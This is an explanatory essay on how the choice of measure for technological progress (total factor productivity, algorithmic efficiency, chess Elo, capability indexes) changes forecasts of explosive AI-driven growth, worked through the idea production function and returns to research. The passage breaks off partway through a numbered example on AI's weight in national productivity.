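# Measuring technological progress for forecasts of explosive AI-driven growth

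## What explosion forecasts ask of a measure of progress

Explosive AI-driven growth is the hypothesis that once AI systems do most of the work of research, technology will advance at a percentage rate that keeps rising, and the whole economy may accelerate too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists and AI researchers have since turned this argument into takeoff models, which describe how fast AI capabilities or economic output grow once AI does a growing share of research and production. With slightly different numbers, the same equations can predict either acceleration without limit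 or progress that slows down.

Forecasts of explosive growth depend most on how strongly technological progress responds to research effort. This is a ratio, so estimating it requires measuring both technology and research effort. Research effort is easy to count in people, hours, dollars or computer chips, but technology is harder to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes that the level of technology "has no natural units", and Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the technology variable in these models should stand for. The choice of measure matters because the same history can show accelerating progress on one scale and steady progress on another.

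### The idea production function

Most takeoff models contain some version of one equation, the idea production function:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

A is the level of technology, in whatever unit the modeller has chosen, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year, so the left side is the percentage growth rate of technology. I is research input, such as the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units used for the other quantities.

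The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the rate of progress from one percent more research input at the same moment. It falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly progress slows as technology advances. With β = 1, a doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve, because people found the easy ideas first.

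The equation comes from *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Growth models of the time, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, in effect set λ = 1 and β = 0, so that doubling the research workforce would permanently double the economy's growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this "scale effect", because research staffs had multiplied since the 1950s without a matching rise in growth. A positive β resolves the contradiction, but it also implies that a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth and that the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

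What Jones wrote to explain the growth of whole economies, others have since applied to single technologies such as computer hardware, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, and the simplest of these takes three lines. Suppose technology and research input both grow at constant percentage rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That can only happen if the growth of I^λ exactly offsets the growth of A^β:

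λ·g_I = β·g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r measures the returns to research. It is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows 6 percent a year and technology grows 3 percent, r is 0.5. In about twelve years at these rates, the number of researchers doubles and technology improves by 41 percent.

This shortcut doesn't require separate values for λ and β (1 and 2 give the same r as 0.4 and 0.8), but its weakness is that it assumes steady growth. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using the number of test runs its developers completed each day as the research input. Efficiency, meaning the inverse of the computation needed for a given strength of play, grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, which makes r about 2.4. When they instead fitted the full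 equation to the detailed record, they got 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. The difference matters for an explosion forecast because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold in the simplest case.

### Exponential growth, explosive growth and singularities

Doubling times are the easiest way to tell kinds of growth apart. In linear growth, the doubling time gets longer. Something that starts at one unit and gains one unit a year doubles after one year, then needs two more years to double again, then four. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In explosive growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

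A singularity is a stronger property, in which the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI systems had taken over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the AI researchers, halving the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings is complete by the end of year four.

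A quantity can have ever-shrinking doubling times without reaching infinity by any finite date. Suppose some measure of AI grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the next, and so on. Ord points out that such a quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is explosive but finite at every date. The first doubling takes 3.7 months and the fourth takes only one month, but the hundredth does not arrive until month 37.

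Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, make the same distinction between a "Type I" explosion, where growth rates rise without bound but are finite at any given time, and a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. In their examples, a Type I explosion occurs when machines make all goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate. If machines also produce all new ideas, the explosion is Type II.

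The distinction is easy to lose because the most common equations don't allow for it. If dA/dt is proportional to A raised to a fixed power, any power above one gives a singularity, so these equations can't describe growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord regards this as an artefact of treating feedback as instantaneous. Real AI systems arrive in generations, each of which people or AI systems have to design and train. If each round of feedback takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so growth can still be explosive but can't reach infinity, however large the gain per round. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; a singularity in the equations is better read as a sign that the model must stop applying before that date.

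Definitions of an explosion vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity, while Tadepalli applies it to any acceleration that sustains itself. Some economists use "explosive growth" to mean output growing ten times as fast as it does today.

### How AI closes the loop

In Jones's economy, research input comes from people, and better technology does not directly make more people. Technology grows at r times the growth rate of the research staff. AI lets better technology add to the research workforce directly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that as AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They estimate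 that if AI did all of this research, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The algebra is short. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, in the sense of how much research work a given chip can do, and let C be the stock of chips. If AI does all the research, research input is the product of the two, I = C·A. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

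(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With the number of chips fixed, the growth rate rises with A whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when r exceeds one. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation reaches its singularity just before year fifteen. Raising β to 0.75 lowers r to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 11 percent longer than the last, and progress gradually slows. An error in r as large as the one the chess shortcut produced would be more than enough to change the forecast from one of these outcomes to the other.

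Cunningham and colleagues generalise this by multiplying the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a one percent change in another. Progress accelerates if the product, called the loop gain, exceeds one. For AI research, the three elasticities are the returns to research (r), the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to better capabilities. When AI does all the research and a one percent gain in efficiency adds one percent to research labour, the loop gain is r. If one percent better software yields only half a percent more research input, perhaps because people still do the bottleneck tasks, r has to exceed two for progress to accelerate.

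In these models, a measure of progress has to capture what research produces, and gains on it have to translate into further research at a known rate. Efficiency gains do so almost by definition, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to modellers. But Ord notes that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same quality, and leaves out any rise in intelligence itself.

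### An explosion in software and an explosion in the economy

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with chips and human staff held fixed. Chan and colleagues single it out because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas factories take time to produce better hardware. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also describes two slower feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it expands chip production.

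Explosive growth across the whole economy also depends on investment. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from machines that can do all human work, including building more machines. If each machine can build a fixed number of others per year, output grows exponentially. If that number keeps rising, so that the stock of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second, growth is explosive even without automated research. They conclude that automating research alone would speed up the transformation but might not cause it.

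When research and investment reinforce each other, a lower r is enough for explosive growth. Erdil and colleagues work through a toy economy in which capital does the research and output pays for more capital. Growth is explosive when r + α is greater than one, where α is the percentage rise in output from one percent more capital. If α is a third, an r of 0.7 is enough, though in the software loop progress would fade at that value. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for many linked sectors, whose technological and economic loops must together overcome diminishing returns.

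The r in that toy economy also differs from the r of the software loop, because its A is the productivity of the whole economy. A software forecast needs a measure of how much AI research a fixed set of chips can perform, while an economic forecast needs a measure of how much a given stock of capital and labour can produce. The first can grow much faster than the second. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while the abilities that matter to most businesses lag behind. In that case, a series on software efficiency would show an explosion while GDP might barely change.

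### Calibrating a model and testing it

Calibrating a model means setting its parameters from data, whereas testing it means checking a prediction against data that could refute it. Papers on takeoff do a lot of calibration, which is easily mistaken for confirmation. Dividing 3 percent growth in technology by 6 percent growth in research input gives an r of 0.5 whether or not the researchers contributed to the improvement, because almost any pair of growing series will yield some value.

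Erdil and colleagues' chess study includes a modest test of whether research input affects progress. They compared the fitted equation with a rival in which λ is zero, meaning that research input has no effect. The Stockfish data counted against the rival (p ≈ 0.004), and when they fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the data, the version with research input predicted the remaining 20 percent slightly better. They still call the evidence weak, because developers may put more effort into a program when it looks most promising, in which case the effort is partly a result of the progress.

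Even if the equation had clearly passed the test, the result would have supported it only for a period when people directed the research. An explosion forecast extends the equation to conditions in which AI does the research and technology is far more advanced than it is now. Ord stresses that returns observed over any finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, unless one assumes that the simple power-law form continues to hold at every higher level of technology.

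Forecasters have proposed or used these measures of progress:

- Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for, and economists often read it as the level of technology.
- Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it.
- Patent counts, like other tallies of discoveries, add up the separate inventions that a field or country records in a year.
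- Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute (the quantity of computation) needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, in training or in use.
- Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
- Capability indexes score what AI systems can do, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or the time horizon of the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time.

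## How the choice of scale changes an explosion forecast

Even two measures of the same thing can give different values of r, the returns to research. Suppose chip engineers double the number of transistors along each millimetre every four years. Because a chip's surface has two dimensions, the number per square millimetre doubles every two years. If the number of engineers doubles every three years, r is 0.75 by the first measure and 1.5 by the second. Only the second value is above one, the usual threshold for an explosion.

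### Powers, roots and the threshold

Transistors per square millimetre are the square of transistors per millimetre, and other powers work the same way. Take a measure A that obeys the idea production function and define a new measure B = A^k, with k positive. A one percent rise in A is a k percent rise in B, so B grows k times as fast. Replacing A with B^(1/k) on the right-hand side gives:

(1/B)(dB/dt) = k·θ·B^(−β/k)·I^λ

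Raising a measure to the power k leaves the form of the equation and λ unchanged, but the pace constant θ becomes k·θ, β becomes β/k, and r becomes k·r. Squaring a measure therefore halves β and doubles r, even though the technology itself hasn't changed. For the same reason, a higher β in one field than in another shows that ideas there are getting harder to find at a faster rate only if the two scales are comparable.

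The threshold moves as well. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the usual rule, r above one, to AI software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, spells out the condition behind the rule, which is that better algorithms must themselves multiply the effective research input. In the software loop they do so one for one, since research input I is C·A, chips times efficiency. In B units the same statement reads I = C·B^(1/k), and the feedback equation becomes:

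(1/B)(dB/dt) = k·θ·C^λ·B^((λ−β)/k)

Growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β, but r on the B scale is k·λ/β, so the condition becomes r > k.

In the earlier example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2. A first doubles in a year, and the singularity comes just before year fifteen. If we instead measure technology by B, the square root of A, β becomes 1 and r falls to 0.6, but the threshold below which growth fades out also falls, from 1 to 0.5. B takes 1.93 years to double for the first time, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and B reaches infinity on the same day as A.

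If a one percent rise in the measure brings s percent more research input, the threshold for r is 1/s. If s is zero, no value of r is high enough. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver. They drew a line at r = 1 on their chart but warned that it "does not always have qualitative significance". For example, a faster linear-programming solver does not do research on linear programming, so the threshold there is not necessarily 1.

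The same correction applies to whole economies. Economists write technology into the production function in two ways. Total factor productivity (TFP) multiplies all of output, as in Y = TFP·K^0.4·L^0.6, where K is capital, L is labour and 0.6 is labour's share of income. Labour-augmenting technology, E, multiplies only the workers, as in Y = K^0.4·(E·L)^0.6. The two formulas give the same output if TFP = E^0.6, or E ≈ TFP^1.67, so when TFP grows 1.2 percent a year, E grows 2 percent.

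For the United States, Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that β is 3.1 for TFP, assuming λ is 1. On the labour-augmenting scale, β is 3.1 × 0.6, or about 1.9, and r rises from 0.32 to 0.54.

Changing the scale does not bring the economy closer to an explosion. In the toy economy where capital does the research, growth is explosive when r + α exceeds one, with r measured for TFP. If the capital share α is 0.4, r must exceed 0.6, the labour share. When r is measured for labour-augmenting technology, it must exceed one. The American estimate is 54 percent of the threshold on either scale. Comparing the labour-augmenting r with the TFP threshold would wrongly give 90 percent.

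### Logarithms and chess ratings

Taking logarithms distorts a series more, because it changes the kind of growth the series shows. Ord explains that a chess player's or program's Elo rating is the logarithm of its playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, and a lead of about 120 points gives odds of two to one. If a program gains 60 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, doubling about every two years. Some papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress in other fields. Ord replies that the chess progress could equally be called exponential, and that it is unclear which description is better.

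Elo ratings fit badly into the idea production function, which uses percentage growth. A gain of 60 points is 2 percent of a rating of 3,000, but it would be 3 percent if everyone's rating were 1,000 points lower, although every prediction about who beats whom would stay the same. Even with an agreed zero, a steady gain in points is a shrinking percentage of a rising rating. If research input kept growing exponentially while ratings rose linearly, r would drift towards zero, as though additional research were producing almost no progress.

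Erdil and colleagues give a rule for choosing between a series X, its logarithm and its exponential, exp(X). The right version is the one that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. For chess, that is the exponential of Elo, which they scale as exp(Elo/143). The 143 comes from a relation published by the Stockfish project, in which doubling a program's speed raises its rating by about 99 points.

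Their efficiency scale still differs from playing strength, because efficiency doubles every 99 points and strength every 120. Efficiency is therefore roughly strength to the power 1.2, so the r of 0.82 that they fitted for efficiency would be about 0.68 for strength. The rule doesn't settle which of the two to use, because any power of an exponentially growing series also grows exponentially. It only narrows the choice to scales that are powers of one another. Picking one of them takes outside knowledge, in this case of how extra speed affects a chess program.

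The rule is also somewhat circular. It selects the scale on which the equation should hold, and an explosion forecast then extrapolates the equation on that scale. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the equation than it would be with a scale chosen for other reasons.

### What survives a change of scale

If the measure is partly a matter of choice, it helps to know which predictions don't depend on it. Ord works this out for a measure A and its logarithm. Suppose the speed of improvement depends only on the level already reached, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to go from today's level to infinity is the integral ∫dA/f(A). A has a singularity if this integral is finite; otherwise, A may grow very fast but stays finite at every date.

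Relabelling the steps doesn't change how long they take, so the integral is the same for A and for ln A. The table shows four of Ord's cases without constants, where t is time and T is the date of the singularity. The column for ln A follows from the one before it.

| dA/dt | A over time | ln A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | e^t | t | no |
| A·ln A | e^(e^t) | e^t | no |
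| A·(ln A)² | e^(1/(T−t)) | 1/(T−t) | yes |
| A² | 1/(T−t) | −ln(T−t) | yes |

In the second row, A is explosive, while ln A grows at a constant percentage rate. So whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the measure, but the last column does not. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same date.

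This result is less informative about forecasts than about infinity, because forecasters mostly want to know how far and how fast a quantity will climb before the model breaks down, and that still depends on the scale. If A starts at 1 and follows the last row towards a singularity in year fifteen, then A = 15/(15 − t). After fourteen years, A has risen to 15 and its logarithm to only 2.7. A week before the singularity, they are about 780 and 6.7. Both become infinite at the same time, but a chart of the logarithm would look unremarkable for most of the period.

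The result also fails for measures that are not similar. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 5 percent of its tasks wrong and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then reaches a singularity in year five, when it becomes infinite. Over the same years, the share of tasks done correctly rises in equal steps from 95 percent to its maximum of 100 percent.

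Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that results from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that his coordinates had produced it. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole, which physicists call an essential singularity.

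METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's test suite. Ord points out that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computation. He also doubts that a rising horizon would much shorten the time between generations of AI, since it measures how long a system can work and gives little information about how fast.

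Effective compute may have the same weakness. Even with unlimited compute, current methods might produce systems that do poorly on tasks whose answers no algorithm can grade. In that case, overall ability would stay finite even if effective compute reached a singularity.

### Why loop gains and growth-rate ratios survive

The loop gain avoids much of this trouble because it is a product of elasticities. Suppose that in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises a capability score by 2 percent, and a one percent higher score raises research effort by 0.3 percent. One percent more efficiency then raises effort by 0.6 percent. Squaring the score changes the first response to 4 percent and the second to 0.15 percent, but their product is still 0.6. At any given moment, the same cancellation holds for every smooth, increasing transformation of the score,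 including logarithms, because the score only links efficiency to effort.

Raising the efficiency measure to a power k also leaves the loop gain unchanged, because it multiplies r by k and divides the response of capabilities to efficiency by k. The calculation is valid only if r and the responses are measured on the same scale.

Tadepalli uses a similar cancellation to avoid measuring the level of technology at all. In his model, the research output of a given stock of chips rises with technology as A^η, where η (eta) is the percentage gain in efficiency from one percent better technology. Replacing A with A^k divides both η and β by k, so data can't determine either one alone, but λη/β stays the same. In steady growth, this combination equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, both of which are observable. Its threshold is one because the scale of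 efficiency isn't arbitrary. Doubling efficiency means that the same chips do twice as much of the research work that AI can handle.

Both papers rely on these cancellations for their calibrations, but the choice of scale matters again when the question is whether capabilities themselves accelerate. To answer that question, Cunningham and colleagues need an extra term, which they call a superelasticity, to measure how the response of capabilities to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. This term depends on the scale. If the score is a power of efficiency, the response is constant and the term is zero. If the score is the logarithm of efficiency, each further one percent of efficiency raises the score by a smaller percentage, so the term is negative. Efficiency could then be accelerating while the percentage growth of the score slowed.

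### A proposal for a canonical unit

A common unit would be one way to end the ambiguity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose the "aggregated nat", which is based on a fixed, public set of benchmark tasks. For each task, they divide the AI system's error by a floor, the lowest error they think any system could achieve, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Capability is the amount by which the weighted average of these logarithms has fallen since a reference date. A gain of one unit means the typical ratio of error to floor has shrunk by a factor of e, about 2.7.

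One way to test for runaway growth is to estimate an elasticity p, the percentage rise in the speed of improvement that goes with a one percent rise in capability. If p stays above one, capability reaches infinity at a finite date in the model.

The proposal would make results easier to reproduce, but its unit is poorly suited to the test because it has a ceiling. If the typical error starts at eight times the floor, the logarithm of the ratio starts at about 2.1 and can fall no further than zero. Capability therefore can't rise by more than about 2.1 units, and it can never become infinite if the floors are right. The ceiling doesn't rule out another kind of singularity that Jafari and colleagues count, in which the speed of improvement becomes infinite at a finite level of capability. Taking the logarithm of the gap between error and floor, instead of their ratio, would remove the ceiling.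 Capability would then become infinite when the error reached the floor, a coordinate singularity like the one with mean time between failures.

The elasticity p also depends on the choice of reference date, although Jafari and colleagues state that it doesn't depend on the weights of the benchmarks or on how anyone rescales the individual errors. Suppose capability now stands at 1 and p is 0.8. If we move the reference date back to when systems were one unit worse, current capability becomes 2. The same recent gain is then half as large in percentage terms, so p doubles to 1.6 and crosses the threshold. Such a shift would stop mattering at very high capability, but the ceiling rules that out.

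The weights also matter if progress is speeding up on some tasks and slowing down on others. Jafari and colleagues propose repeating the analysis on a separate family of benchmarks and checking that the two results agree. This is a sensible precaution, but agreement wouldn't show how much research a system with a given score can do. Without that link, nobody knows which value of p or r would be enough for an explosion.

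### What a usable measure needs

A measure of progress has to meet five requirements before it can support an explosion forecast.

1. Its link to the feedback loop is known. Someone has to be able to say by what percentage research input rises when the measure rises one percent, since this sets the threshold for r. For AI software, Tadepalli argues that the relevant quantity is efficiency in running trained models, because it determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. He uses estimates of efficiency in training only as a supplement.

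2. It is independent of the research input. Erdil and colleagues note that researchers have used patents both as a measure of effort and as a measure of results. With the same patents on both sides of the equation, r would come out at one whatever the inventors had achieved.

3. A matching input series exists. For a chess program, the input could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and r comes out lower. Sometimes no series will do. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors on why they gave up on the price of light, which has an excellent historical record. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and they could not construct a series covering all the research involved.

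4. It has enough resolution in time. The idea production function has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least four readings of A even if the data contain no noise. The readings also have to carry separate information. American TFP and the estimated number of researchers rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 (a correlation of 0.974) that, by the reckoning of Erdil and colleagues, 67 annual observations are worth about three for telling λ and β apart. The ratio r suffers much less from this. For an explosion that runs its course in a year or two, annual figures would supply only one or two readings of any kind.

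5. It stays stable once AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, which lets them apply returns estimated from human research to research by AI. The measure of efficiency can shift as well. Suppose running an AI system involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI research can improve only one of them. Even if that process became infinitely efficient, the system as a whole would need half as much compute as before, a gain of a factor of two. A series that tracked only the improvable process would show a singularity.

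## Total factor productivity

Jones wrote the idea production function with total factor productivity (TFP) in mind, and TFP is still the first measure economists use when they need a single number for a country's technology. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. It therefore includes new technology along with everything the statisticians left out or measured badly.

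### Growth accounting

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow worked out how to calculate TFP growth. His production function is the one from the previous section, with A for TFP and α for the exponent on capital:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory for the website The Roots of Progress, gives the usual justification, which is that a second, identical car factory with equally good staff will make as many cars as the first.

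Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time turns the product into a sum of growth rates:

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L, and therefore g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1−α)·g_L

Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labour, but they have to infer α. If firms compete, and pay for each machine and worker what the last one adds to output, α equals capital's share of national income. Erdil and colleagues describe the standard practice as dividing total wages by GDP to get labour's share and assigning the rest to capital.

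Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, capital 4 percent and labour 1 percent, and capital's share is 0.4. Capital accounts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of the growth and labour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth, also known as the Solow residual.

Solow applied this to the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per worker more than doubled, while capital per worker rose only about 30 percent. With a capital share of around a third, that increase in capital raises output per worker by about 9 percent, so nearly all the growth had to come from A. Solow put A's share at 87.5 percent, which surprised economists who had thought of growth mainly as capital accumulation.

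The residual is a small difference between large numbers, so it is sensitive to measurement error. If output in the example really grew 3.3 percent instead of 3 percent, TFP growth was 1.1 percent instead of 0.8. A 10 percent error in output growth therefore causes an error of almost 40 percent in TFP growth. A steady-growth estimate of r, the returns to research, is off by the same percentage as TFP growth.

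The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the official American figure in the same way, but with more detailed data. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025, while their capital grew 2.7 percent and their labour 1.1 percent. Together the inputs grew 1.7 percent, and TFP grew 0.8 percent (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). In its full calculations, the bureau combines 90 types of asset according to what each would cost to rent, and weights hours of work by what people of each age, education and sex earn.

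### What else the residual contains

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes TFP as the joint result of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources "and other factors". Some of the factors besides technological change are large enough to outweigh the effect of a year or even a decade of it.

In a boom, a restaurant fills tables that were empty the year before. It has the same kitchen and the same payroll, so its TFP rises even though its technology hasn't changed. Fernald (2012), in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*, tried to remove this effect from US data by adjusting for how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. The adjustment can be larger than measured TFP growth itself. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which updates Fernald's series on its web page *Total Factor Productivity*,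 estimates that TFP grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Utilisation rose 2.3 percent, so adjusted TFP fell 2.1 percent.

Measures of TFP also need to account for changes in who is working. In 2020, American firms laid off mostly less-skilled workers, and the bureau's index of labour quality rose 2.8 percent. Counting only hours would have added about 1.7 percentage points to measured TFP growth that year (2.8 times labour's weight of roughly 0.6). In ordinary years the index rises about 0.5 percent, so correcting for labour quality lowers measured TFP growth by about 0.3 points. Measured growth has averaged 0.9 percent since 1987 and would be about a third higher without this correction.

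AI complicates the correction. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) cites an experiment in which an AI assistant raised the output of novice customer-service workers by 34 percent, and suggests that such gains could appear in the statistics as better labour quality. However, the bureau's method measures labour quality by age, education and sex, which an AI assistant does not change, so most of the gain would go into the residual instead.

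The same workers and machines also produce less when they are in the wrong firms. Erdil and colleagues point to a 2022 growth model by Jones that has a separate term for this misallocation. If TFP grows 1.2 percent a year and 0.3 points come from moving resources to better uses, ideas account for only 0.9 points, and r is a quarter lower. Bad institutions have the opposite effect, pulling TFP growth below the growth of ideas. A commenter on *Draft for comment* gives the example of Venezuela, where TFP dropped although the country had not lost any ideas.

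Market power distorts the weights on capital and labor. Suppose a tenth of national income is monopoly profit. The accounts count all income except wages as capital income, so a measured capital share of 0.4 consists of 0.3 in actual capital costs and 0.1 in profit. Capital's true share of costs is 0.3 out of 0.9, or one third. With this weight, productivity growth in the earlier example is 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1.0 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

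In the idea production function, A is supposed to be everything research produces, but total factor productivity leaves part of it out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software and research and development (R&D) as capital, so total factor productivity includes only what research yields beyond the ordinary return on R&D capital, such as its benefits to other firms. In 2024, the R&D stock contributed 0.7 percentage points to the 2.7 percent growth in capital input. Capital input has a weight of about 0.4, so the Bureau attributed nearly 0.3 points of output growth to R&D capital.

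### The productivity J-curve

The measured capital stock omits many other investments in knowledge. Sytsma compares spending $100 million on a factory with spending $100 million on developing an AI model, redesigning a business around it and retraining the staff. The accounts treat the factory as investment but much of the AI spending as an operating cost.

Measured TFP can fall and then rise when firms invest in know-how that statisticians don't count, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Suppose an economy that produces 100 units of output moves 2 percent of its workers and machines from production to reorganising firms around AI. Measured output drops to 98 while inputs stay the same, so measured TFP falls 2 percent. The economy is still producing 100 units, but two of them are unrecorded know-how. When the reorganisation is finished,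 the workers and machines return to production, and the know-how raises output by 3 percent. Measured output is now 103, so TFP appears to have grown about 5 percent from its low point, but some of that growth is a return on the uncounted investment.

Electricity followed a similar path over a longer period. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but according to Sytsma, American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. The first buyers had only replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The larger gains came when firms rearranged their factory floors, which they could do because electric motors could supply power wherever it was needed.

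People usually cite the J-curve to explain why AI has had so little visible effect on productivity, but it also makes an explosion in growth harder to detect. Measured productivity growth understates true growth while firms adapt and overstates it when they collect the benefits, so the measured rate can rise for years even if technology is advancing at a constant pace.

### Price indexes and new goods

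To calculate real output, statisticians divide the money value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation by half a percentage point, they understate output growth and TFP growth by the same amount. The errors are largest for goods that are new or improving quickly.

A study of light by the economist William Nordhaus shows how large these errors can be. Conventional indexes tracked the prices of lamps and fuels. Nordhaus calculated the price of light per lumen-hour and found that the conventional approach had overstated the rise in its price by a factor of roughly a thousand since 1800, or about 3.6 percent a year.

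AI products pose the same difficulty. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it becomes twice as useful, a price index that tracks the subscription shows no change, so measured output per subscriber doesn't grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) observe that software prices have recently risen, perhaps partly because software now comes with AI features. To the extent that this explains the increase, customers are paying for a better product, and treating the increase as inflation hides real growth. GDP mostly excludes services that are free to users.

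Errors in measuring prices can raise or lower measured TFP. If statisticians miss an improvement in computer chips, they understate chipmakers' output, which lowers measured TFP. They also understate the capital of every firm that buys the chips, which raises measured TFP.

The American estimate of r that Erdil and colleagues cite is 0.32, but in the toy economy where capital does the research, r must exceed 0.6 for growth to explode. Since r is proportional to TFP growth, true TFP growth would have to be roughly twice the measured rate for r to reach that threshold. If the measured rate is 1.2 percent a year, this would require a bias of about one percentage point a year across the whole economy. Nordhaus's figure for light is much larger, but light is a tiny part of what people buy, and few other products have improved as much.

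### Why fast progress in AI may barely move the total

National TFP growth is the average of productivity growth across sectors, weighted by each sector's share of the economy's value added. (If sector productivity also counts purchased materials as an input, the right weight is the sector's sales divided by GDP, a result known as Hulten's theorem.) A sector that produces 1 percent of value added therefore contributes only a hundredth of its productivity growth to the total, and its weight can shrink as it becomes more productive.

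In a hypothetical economy, AI services make up 1 percent of spending. Productivity in the rest of the economy grows 1 percent a year, and AI productivity doubles every year relative to the rest.

1. A doubling in one year is a continuously compounded growth rate of 69 percent, which is the form growth accounting uses. At a weight of 1 percent, it adds 0.7 points to total TFP growth, which comes to 1.7 percent.

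2. Competition passes the gain on to customers, so the price of AI services halves relative to other prices.

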